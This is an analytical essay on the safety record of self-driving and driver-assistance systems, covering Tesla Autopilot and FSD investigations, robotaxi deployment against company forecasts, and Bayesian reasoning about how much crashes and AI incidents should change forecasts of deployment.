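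Its test center also drove cars with the interior camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Presumably the cars fell back on the steering wheel sensor, which would mean a driver could undo part of the remedy by blocking the camera. Drivers could also turn off the optional setting while the car was moving.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not end these failures, but not whether it made them rarer. NHTSA asked Tesla for the right data to find out, namely the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. The agency doesn't seem to have published those figures or any decision on the recall.

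NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic has to turn. A carmaker can improve its software without calling the old version defective. This may get a repair to drivers sooner, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn what was wrong.

### A fault that did fade

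The record is better for needless braking. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 Teslas after reports of cars slowing suddenly with nothing in front of them, and Tesla released a software update early that year. According to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), there were 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

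Complaints are usually a poor measure of reliability, but these came from a fixed group of cars, so growing sales can't have distorted the trend. Some owners may have got used to a fault and stopped complaining, but that is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

NHTSA closed the case on July 2, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

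It may matter that owners notice whenever a car brakes for nothing. Their complaints gave Tesla plenty of reports and a commercial reason to act. But an owner whose car fails to detect parked fire trucks sees no sign of the problem on the thousands of trips when none is there.

### Newer software, newer faults

Full Self-Driving (FSD) attempts much more than Autopilot did in 2018, so it can fail in more ways. For example, FSD can misread traffic lights, which Autopilot didn't try to read in 2018. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas over reports that they broke traffic laws with FSD on. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) put the total at 58 incidents, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

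In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when fog, dust or glare had degraded the picture. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, and found that FSD had not detected the poor visibility or had not alerted the driver until immediately before the crash. As in Culver City, the cars depended on drivers who had been given no reason to worry.

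Tesla was slow to start on a fix after the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update the day after that. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update. The agency then moved the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* described this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

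### Settlements, verdicts and names

Lawsuits can push a company to fix a fault even when regulators don't. Tesla settled the lawsuit over the Mountain View crash with Walter Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial, on confidential terms, so less became public than might have otherwise.

A Florida case did reach a jury. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and struck a young couple, killing the woman, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury put the damages at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of them, about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million as punishment, for a total of $243 million.

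Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict. The judge refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and several outside groups filed briefs on its side that July:

- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.
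- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict overturned, or the punitive part cut to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. Counting only Tesla's share, that would be about $128 million.
- A business coalition objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), which listed the appeal as pending.

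The coalition's objection is the most relevant to whether faults get fixed. If a company is liable only for falling below the industry's usual practice, it has little legal reason to adopt a better safeguard before most of its competitors do, as General Motors did with its head-tracking camera. But a jury that knows how a crash happened can easily overrate a feature that would have prevented that particular crash.

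The foundation's argument is weaker. McGee's larger share of the blame already reduced what Tesla owes the victims. Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a carmaker's conduct can deserve punishment even when the driver is mostly responsible for the crash. The appeals court has to decide whether Tesla's did.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 an administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending the company's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department first gave Tesla time to comply, and Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California. RTTNews' *NHTSA opens investigation into fatal Tesla crash in Texas* also attributes the name change to the dispute with the state. Tesla had already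 renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Since January 2026, new Teslas in the United States and Canada have come with cruise control as standard instead of Autopilot, and buyers have to pay for FSD if they want the car to steer as well. Cars already on the road kept Autopilot. The change drops a misleading name from new cars, but it also encourages new customers to buy a system that is designed to do more of the driving and needs just as much supervision.

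### Crash reports with the details blacked out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first this covered any crash in which someone was hurt or a vehicle needed towing. In June 2025, the agency changed the rule so that a tow alone no longer requires a report for these systems, and gave companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes.

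Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the reports, nearly 4,000 in all, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Lambert, who writes for the electric-car site Electrek, accepts that Tesla probably also has the most miles, but he objects to its secrecy. Tesla blacks out the description of the crash in 99.9 percent of its reports, along with the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost no descriptions.

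Public crash reports omit the software version, which is the biggest obstacle to finding out whether faults have been fixed. If a Tesla hits a parked truck in 2026, a reader can't tell whether it was running the latest update or software from years earlier. The reports also don't reliably distinguish Autopilot from FSD.

The count also has gaps. In 2025, NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had apparently not reported crashes promptly, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). NHTSA also learned that limitations in Tesla's data and labeling had kept the company from identifying crashes consistently, which could have led to under-reporting. Even with these gaps, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a monthly record of 236 known crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal.

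Lambert identifies individual crashes by comparing the time, city and car model in a report with local news coverage. The cases he and others published in the fall of 2026 resemble the older crashes to varying degrees.

| Place | What the Tesla did | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Buena Vista, New Jersey | Ran a stop sign | Key Largo |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Crossed a highway median | Mountain View, loosely |
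| Vinemont, Alabama | Left the highway | Mountain View, loosely |
| Two other crashes | Stood still in a live traffic lane | None |

The crash in Buena Vista, described in Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026), is the best candidate for a fault that recurred. Seven years after the Key Largo crash, a Tesla with driver assistance on could evidently still run a stop sign without its software or the driver stopping it. The crashes in Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) and *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (2026) are harder to classify, because a car can leave its lane when the software steers it out, as in Mountain View, or when the driver does.

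The stationary cars may be a sign of a new fault. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported that Tesla had redacted the reasons they stopped. They may have braked to a stop needlessly, which would be far more dangerous than the brief slowing that NHTSA had judged a low hazard two months earlier. Or they may have stopped as designed because their drivers had ignored every warning, though stopping on a fast road can be deadly.

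### The house in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, failed to make a required right turn, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had kept pressing it after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

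Both accounts were partly right. NTSB's preliminary *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that the driver had switched on FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Police had already arrested the driver for manslaughter on July 1, and the victim's family has sued Tesla, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

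That makes a software fault much less likely, though the NTSB hasn't named a probable cause and its data don't show why the driver pressed the pedal. The design can still be disputed when a driver overrides the system. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator in Key Largo, and the jury held Tesla partly responsible.

Initial reports had overstated the software's role in an earlier crash. After a Model S crash killed two men near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat. When NTSB (2021) investigators tested a similar car at the site, they could turn on the cruise control but not Autosteer, so the full Autopilot system could not have been running there. The NTSB later concluded that the driver had been at the wheel, drunk and speeding.

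NHTSA opened its own special investigation of the Katy crash, one of nearly 50 it has begun since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. About two dozen people died in those crashes. The agency opens more than 100 special investigations a year across the industry, many of them because the technology is new, so the Tesla total reflects the agency's interest in Tesla as well as the number of failures.

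The Katy crash also shows how little the word "engaged" means in a federal crash report. FSD was apparently on within 30 seconds of the impact, so the crash would count as one involving driver assistance. Because the description was blacked out, readers of the report could not learn about the accelerator. The public knows about it because the NTSB recovered the car's data. The same uncertainty applies to the three fatal crashes Hill and Parkinson reported in November.

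## How did self-driving deployment compare with the forecasts?

Driverless taxis reached the public one to three years later than the leading companies had forecast, and the large fleets promised for the early 2020s still didn't exist in late 2026. The crashes explain little of this delay. Tesla missed its first deadline before Uber's test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and Ford missed its deadline without having had a comparable crash.

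### What the companies promised

In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he said he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Most would be cars that customers already owned, which Tesla would make driverless with a software update. Owners could then rent them out as taxis if regulators allowed it. Ford, General Motors and Waymo planned to run their own fleets.

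| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: ride-hailing cars without steering wheels | August 2016 | 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | Abandoned |
| Tesla: coast-to-coast drive | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla doesn't appear to have made it | Nearly 9 years so far |
| GM: driverless taxis in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise started in San Francisco in 2022 | About 3 years |
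| Waymo: public taxi service | Early 2018 | End of 2018 | Began in December 2018 with safety operators, and without them in October 2020 | None, or almost 2 years |
| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | March 2018 | About 2022 | About 4,500 vehicles and over 70,000 paid trips a day | About 4 years so far |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | About 1,300 | Almost 6 years so far |

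How late Waymo was depends on what counts as keeping its promise. Waymo One opened on time in 2018 in the suburbs of Phoenix, but only to a few hundred people who had already been trying the cars, and with an operator behind the wheel. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 22 months later, partly because the pandemic stopped its public rides for about seven months in 2020.

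The forecasts of when service would start were much more accurate than the forecasts of scale. Waymo and Cruise each had a driverless service within about three years of the promised date. But Tesla has roughly one robotaxi for every 770 that Musk expected, and Waymo provides about 7 percent of the daily trips it had planned for. The companies seem to have assumed that mass deployment would quickly follow the first working car.

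### A sceptic's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates running to 2050, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. He was reacting to what he saw as hype, including fears that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He has scored his predictions every January since.

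| Prediction for the United States | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such services in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 in early 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 13 to 15 areas in November 2026 |
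| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks has already declared the 50-city prediction correct. He argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo could double its cities in 2026 but not quintuple them in 2027. That seems right, but a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens early, so this one would count as correct even if driverless taxis never reached 50 cities. Brooks's good record shows that the executives were too optimistic, but not that he knew how long the work would take. He acknowledges that the San Francisco service, the clearest case of one of these events happening, came eight years before his date.

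Brooks doesn't fully concede the point, because the cars can ask remote staff for help and his original definition of a driverless car allows no human input. He is similarly strict with other people's forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews 20 forecasts by executives, 18 of them due by the end of 2025, and finds that none came true. A more lenient judge might count some of them as correct but late.

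In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyzed Waymo's filings with California's utilities commission for the third quarter of 2026. They list 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, which is one every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving. Brooks wrote that remote staff are believed to step in much more often, every few miles. But a service in which about 96 of 100 rides need no such stop is much closer to what the companies promised than Brooks suggested.

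### From Phoenix to half a million rides a week

Cruise, Waymo's main rival in the early years, began commercial driverless service in San Francisco in 2022 and expanded to other cities. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was meant to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

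California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology, and Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide. Cruise had not made the dragging clear to regulators, and it later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. Fortune (2024) attributed the withdrawal to Cruise's handling of the accident, which fits the sequence of events better than the crash alone does. Cruise returned to some cities in May 2024 with safety drivers, but in December GM stopped funding its robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

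Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, when it operated in ten cities, according to Oh. Its weekly rides doubled every six or seven months over that period. Growth then seems to have slowed. On November 17, 2026, a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, which estimates the true number at 550,000 to 700,000.

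The operators count different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

| Operator | Where | Vehicles | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 to 15 US areas | 4,488 | Over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Tesla | Mostly Texas and Florida | About 1,300 | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week to mid-October |
| Zoox (Amazon) | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | Small pilot fleet | Limited rides |
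| Apollo Go (Baidu) | 30 cities, some only for testing | Not in its latest results | About 1.6 million autonomous miles a week |
| Pony.ai | Several Chinese cities, and a trial in Zagreb | 2,768 | Passenger fares up nearly 400% in a year |
| WeRide | Over 60 cities in 13 countries | Over 1,800 | No comparable figure |

Waymo's vehicle count comes from a November recall of its whole fleet, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) puts the number of areas at 13, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) puts it at 15, probably because they divide metropolitan regions differently.

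Tesla's figures call for more caution. It had registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas by mid-November, compared with Waymo's 1,321, but IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) notes that registered cars may not be carrying passengers yet. The figure of about 1,300 in service comes from a crowdsourced tracker. In early December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but did not make clear how many had a human supervisor, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. After Tesla exceeded Waymo's average mileage in Austin for one week, Musk said that the contest with Waymo "was never a real contest". Nationally, Waymo's average mileage from the spring was about seven times Tesla's mileage in its best week, as Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

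Tesla's total mileage without a safety monitor grew fast, though, from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by September 3, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

In China, Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter and has passed 390 million kilometers (some 240 million miles) in total, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) repeats a target of 3,500 vehicles by the end of the year. Zoox is well behind the others. In mid-2026, Brooks did not yet consider it really open to the public.

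### What caused the delays?

The pauses in testing after the Tempe crash were too short and affected too few companies to explain most of the shortfall in deployment. Uber stopped for nine months, and Toyota also suspended its American road tests for a time. Waymo kept testing and launched its Phoenix service in December 2018. Cruise voluntarily postponed its 2019 launch to do more testing. Even if the whole industry had lost nine months, that would explain only a small part of Tesla's or Waymo's shortfall in scale.

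Rare situations are a better explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and that a car meets each one once per million miles on average. The chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind after m million miles is

e^(−m)

After 1 million miles, the fleet has still not met about 370 of the 1,000 kinds of situation. After 3 million miles, roughly what Uber's fleet had driven, about 50 are left, and the cars meet one of them every 20,000 miles. At that rate, a thousand taxis each driving 100 miles a day would meet five a day, while ten test cars driving the same distance each would meet one every 20 days, which makes the system look almost finished. Real situations vary in rarity, and some come up only once in hundreds of millions of miles, so the last ones take far longer to find.

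Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. He expected the first ones to have narrow uses because the problem was so complex.

Waymo was still finding such situations after more than 100 million driverless miles. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A small test fleet would probably never have revealed this fault, because it appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help at the same time.

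Which companies survived depended mostly on funding. Argo AI closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying for it. The same year, as investors were leaving the industry, Pony.ai's chief executive told all staff that the first goal was to "stay alive", according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). The company relied on its trucks for income, and its robotaxi revenue fell from about $9.0 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, kept funding it. Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026, including $13 billion from Alphabet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

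High costs help explain why fleets stayed small after the technology worked. Baidu's sixth-generation robotaxi cost 204,600 yuan in 2024, 60 percent less than the previous model. Pony.ai says its cars now cover their running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but the company as a whole still loses money. Waymo also has to pay for miles driven without passengers, which made up 47.9 percent of its California miles in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter.

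Regulation has affected where companies operate more than when their technology was ready. Arizona required almost nothing of companies, yet Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the public there until October 2020. Rules may have limited Tesla's deployment more recently, since most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

The need for detailed maps is another common explanation, but it can't be a very tight limit now. Waymo maps an area before serving it, which must add some work in each new city, yet it went from five cities at the end of 2025 to 14 in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla, which says it doesn't depend on such maps, took more than five years longer than Waymo to begin driverless service.

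### Did a serious incident decide a company's fate?

Uber and Cruise both left the self-driving business within about three years of their worst crash. These two exits alone are not strong evidence that one crash can end a company's program, because the comparison should also include companies that had no such crash and companies that had incidents and kept growing.

| Company | Incident | Afterwards |
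|---|---|---|
| Uber | Test vehicle killed a pedestrian, 2018 | Resumed testing after nine months, gave up the unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | Car dragged a pedestrian, 2023 | Never resumed driverless rides, lost its funding in 2024 |
| Apollo Go | Many cars stopped in Wuhan, March 2026 | Suspended service there, grew elsewhere |
| Waymo | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Left the freeways twice, set a ridership record in between |
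| Argo AI | None comparable | Closed in 2022 |

Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and their incidents differed greatly in severity. Companies that drive more have more incidents, so the survivors will have had some. Still, Argo's closure shows that avoiding a bad crash wasn't enough to survive, and GM's stated reasons for closing Cruise would have applied even without its crash. The crash probably hastened the decision by setting back Cruise's growth a year while Waymo expanded.

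In the recent Chinese case, an incident at one company slowed others. After the cars stopped in Wuhan, Baidu suspended commercial service across the city. Regulators told the whole industry to inspect itself, and several companies expanded more slowly, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Eight months later, Baidu's Apollo Go was still running road tests in one Wuhan district to prepare for a phased return. Yet its driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170 percent in the third quarter.

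Waymo's first pause in freeway driving, which began in May 2026 and lasted just over two months, gives a rough measure of how much an interruption reduces ridership. Its California rides averaged 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September, after the cars had begun returning to freeways. Ridership recovered quickly, though the pause may not be the only reason it dipped.

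The second pause could last longer. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

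### Which camp was right?

The crashes led some people to conclude, wrongly, that driverless cars were decades away. Waymo was carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2024 when the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. That order applied to Cruise, not Waymo. Waymo's weekly rides grew at least tenfold over the next two years or so, and its crash rates are well below those of human drivers.

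Sceptics have continued to extrapolate too far from one company's troubles. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its Cybercab was years from realistic deployment. He had good reasons, including Tesla's long record of missed promises and its tiny fleet, which had human monitors. But by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*), and in September the Cybercab was carrying members of the public there.

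The people who saw the crashes as a brief setback were right that development would continue, but most of their schedules were badly wrong. They also tended to treat each crash as one company's bad luck. The Tempe and Cruise crashes both involved a person in the road whose position the software handled badly, and situations like these took years of further work. Adding three years to every forecast in 2018 would have given fairly accurate dates for the first driverless services, but the dates for large fleets would still have been far too early.

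Company forecasts have improved since then, at least at Waymo. It promised to open in five new American cities in 2026 and had done so by March. Its ride forecast was less accurate. In February it aimed for a million rides a week by the end of the year, which would have required growth to continue at nearly its recent pace. FutureSearch now considers that highly improbable.

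## How much should an incident change a forecast of AI deployment?

An incident should change a forecast only to the extent that it was more likely under one view of the technology than under another. By that standard, the death in Tempe was strong evidence about Uber's fleet but weak evidence about when other companies would launch. The headlines about Facebook's agents provided almost no evidence about AI products.

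### Weighing a death in a small fleet

The calculation is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the incident = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the incident if one hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that in early 2018 a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses about Uber's test fleet. Either it has the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or it is 30 times as deadly. Over an assumed 3 million miles, the chance of at least one death is 3.22 percent in the first case and 62.5 percent in the second, so

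likelihood ratio = 62.5 ÷ 3.22 ≈ 19.4

If the forecaster gave the worse hypothesis a 20 percent chance before the crash, the odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. After the crash, they are 0.25 × 19.4 ≈ 4.9, a probability of 83 percent. A forecaster who started at 1 percent should end at 16 percent.

The answer also depends on how bad the rival hypothesis is.

| Rival hypothesis: fleet's death rate | Chance of at least one death | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
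|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the human rate | 9.3% | 2.9 | 42% |
| 10 times | 28% | 8.7 | 68% |
| 30 times | 62.5% | 19.4 | 83% |
| 100 times | 96% | 29.9 | 88% |

The death alone only weakly distinguishes between these hypotheses, which is why the confidence interval for Uber's death rate was so wide. Its likelihood ratio can't exceed about 31, because a fleet certain to kill someone would be only about 31 times as likely to do so as a fleet with the human death rate. A stronger conclusion requires other evidence, such as the discovery that Uber had programmed its cars to delay emergency braking.

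### From one company to another

The crash bears on other companies only if their cars are likely to share Uber's faults. Suppose the forecaster also gives a second company a 20 percent chance of having a very dangerous fleet. The two companies use similar sensors and hire from the same laboratories, so the forecaster raises that to 25 percent if Uber's fleet is dangerous, and lowers it to 18.75 percent if it isn't. (These average to 20 percent before the crash, as they must.) With Uber at 83 percent, the second company's figure becomes

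0.83 × 25% + 0.17 × 18.75% ≈ 24%

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company launches in two years if its cars are about as safe as human drivers, and in five years if they are far less safe. The average forecast for Uber moves from 2.6 years to 4.5. For the second company, it moves from 2.6 years to 2.7, a delay of about six weeks.

A forecaster might instead ask whether the whole industry's cars were 30 times as deadly as human drivers, which means also counting the fleets that killed nobody. If four other companies had each driven 3 million miles without a death, that record would be about 44 times more likely at the human death rate than at 30 times that rate. This outweighs the factor of 19.4 in the other direction from Uber's crash. The five records together would therefore cut the odds of the industry-wide hypothesis by more than half.

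Miles without a death rarely make the news, but they are evidence too. Every million such miles multiplies the odds of the "30 times as deadly" hypothesis by about 0.73. Someone who revises a forecast after every crash but never after a month without one will end up too pessimistic, even if each revision is the right size.

### Weighing the Facebook headlines

The likelihood ratio for the Facebook story was close to 1. For the headlines to appear, a laboratory had to train two agents on a reward that gave no credit for using English, and journalists had to find the transcript while Musk and Zuckerberg were arguing about AI. Neither event depends much on how often AI products fail. If such headlines had a 33 percent chance of appearing when most AI products were unreliable and a 30 percent chance when most were reliable, the ratio would be 1.1. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that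 most products were unreliable would then move to 52 percent.

Repetition can make weak evidence of this kind look strong. If twenty outlets rewrite one blog post, a reader who treats each article as a separate finding will multiply together twenty factors of 1.1 and get 6.7. That would move the same belief from 50 percent to 87 percent, although the last nineteen articles added no evidence.

The experiment itself was good evidence about language drift, and a developer planning to train agents in the same way had reason to change the plan. But the problem was easy to fix, so even the experiment gave little reason to expect delays in deployment.

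### More failures from a better system

A rising number of incidents can mislead a forecaster. If people use an AI system four times as much each year while its failure rate halves, the number of incidents doubles each year even though the system is becoming more reliable.

| Year | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 million | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |
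| 3 | 16 million | 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 64 million | 1 in 8,000 | 8,000 |

By year 4 there are eight times as many failures, even though each task is one-eighth as likely to fail. Failures rise whenever use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If use levels off in year 5 and the rate halves again, failures drop to 4,000. Uneven reporting would make these numbers even harder to interpret.

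The count of failures grew because deployment was speeding up, so its growth was not a sign that deployment was about to stall. The total still matters because eight thousand failures can hurt more people than one thousand, and regulators respond to harm as well as to rates. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 even though the company's crash rate was well below that of human drivers. The rate is the better guide to whether the technology works, but the count may help predict what governments will do.

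### From a good demonstration to dependable use

The opposite mistake is to see a system succeed and assume that it is nearly ready. In Crooked Timber's *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), a forecaster admits to this mistake. Successful desert trials had suggested that the technology had arrived, "when in fact only the easiest part of the problem was solved".

Some of the gap arises because errors compound across steps. If a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ.

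| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step task. A customer who runs the task once has that chance of success, but a developer can make an impressive video by trying five times and showing only a success. The chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 percent.

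AI agents seem to have trouble with long sequences of actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for each step.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from 2025. On tasks that took a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. But users could depend on an agent like this if they knew beforehand which tasks were in each third.

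The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps end in a lasting error, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Making a tenth as many mistakes would raise the success rate by the same amount.

### What an error costs

How reliable a system has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Let V be the value of a success and C the cost of an error. Using the system pays if

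p × V > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (V + C)

Suppose a success saves $50.

| Cost of an error | Example | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Throwing away a bad draft | 9% |
| $500 | Redoing a day's work | 91% |
| $50,000 | Losing a major customer | 99.9% |
| $5 million | Killing someone | 99.999% |

The dollar figures are illustrative, but they show why a model can be useful for drafting but useless for driving. A tenfold improvement in reliability may open up many new uses or none, depending on which thresholds it crosses.

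Checking results lowers the required success rate. If a reviewer charges $10 to check each result and catches 99 percent of the bad ones, and the caught errors cost nothing more, the required rate in the $50,000 error example falls from 99.9 percent to about 93 percent. Being able to undo a mistake also lowers the required rate, because it reduces C.

Driving errors are harder to catch and undo than errors in code, which developers can test for a week before anyone relies on it. Nobody can review a turn before the car makes it, or undo a collision. A human supervisor may have only a second or two to catch an error, and automation complacency makes them less likely to do so.

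### Is driving a good guide to other AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the slow arrival of driverless cars is fairly typical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, such as a large language model; the development of products that use it; early adoption; and the longer period in which people adapt to it. A breakthrough in the first stage may have little effect on the last for years.

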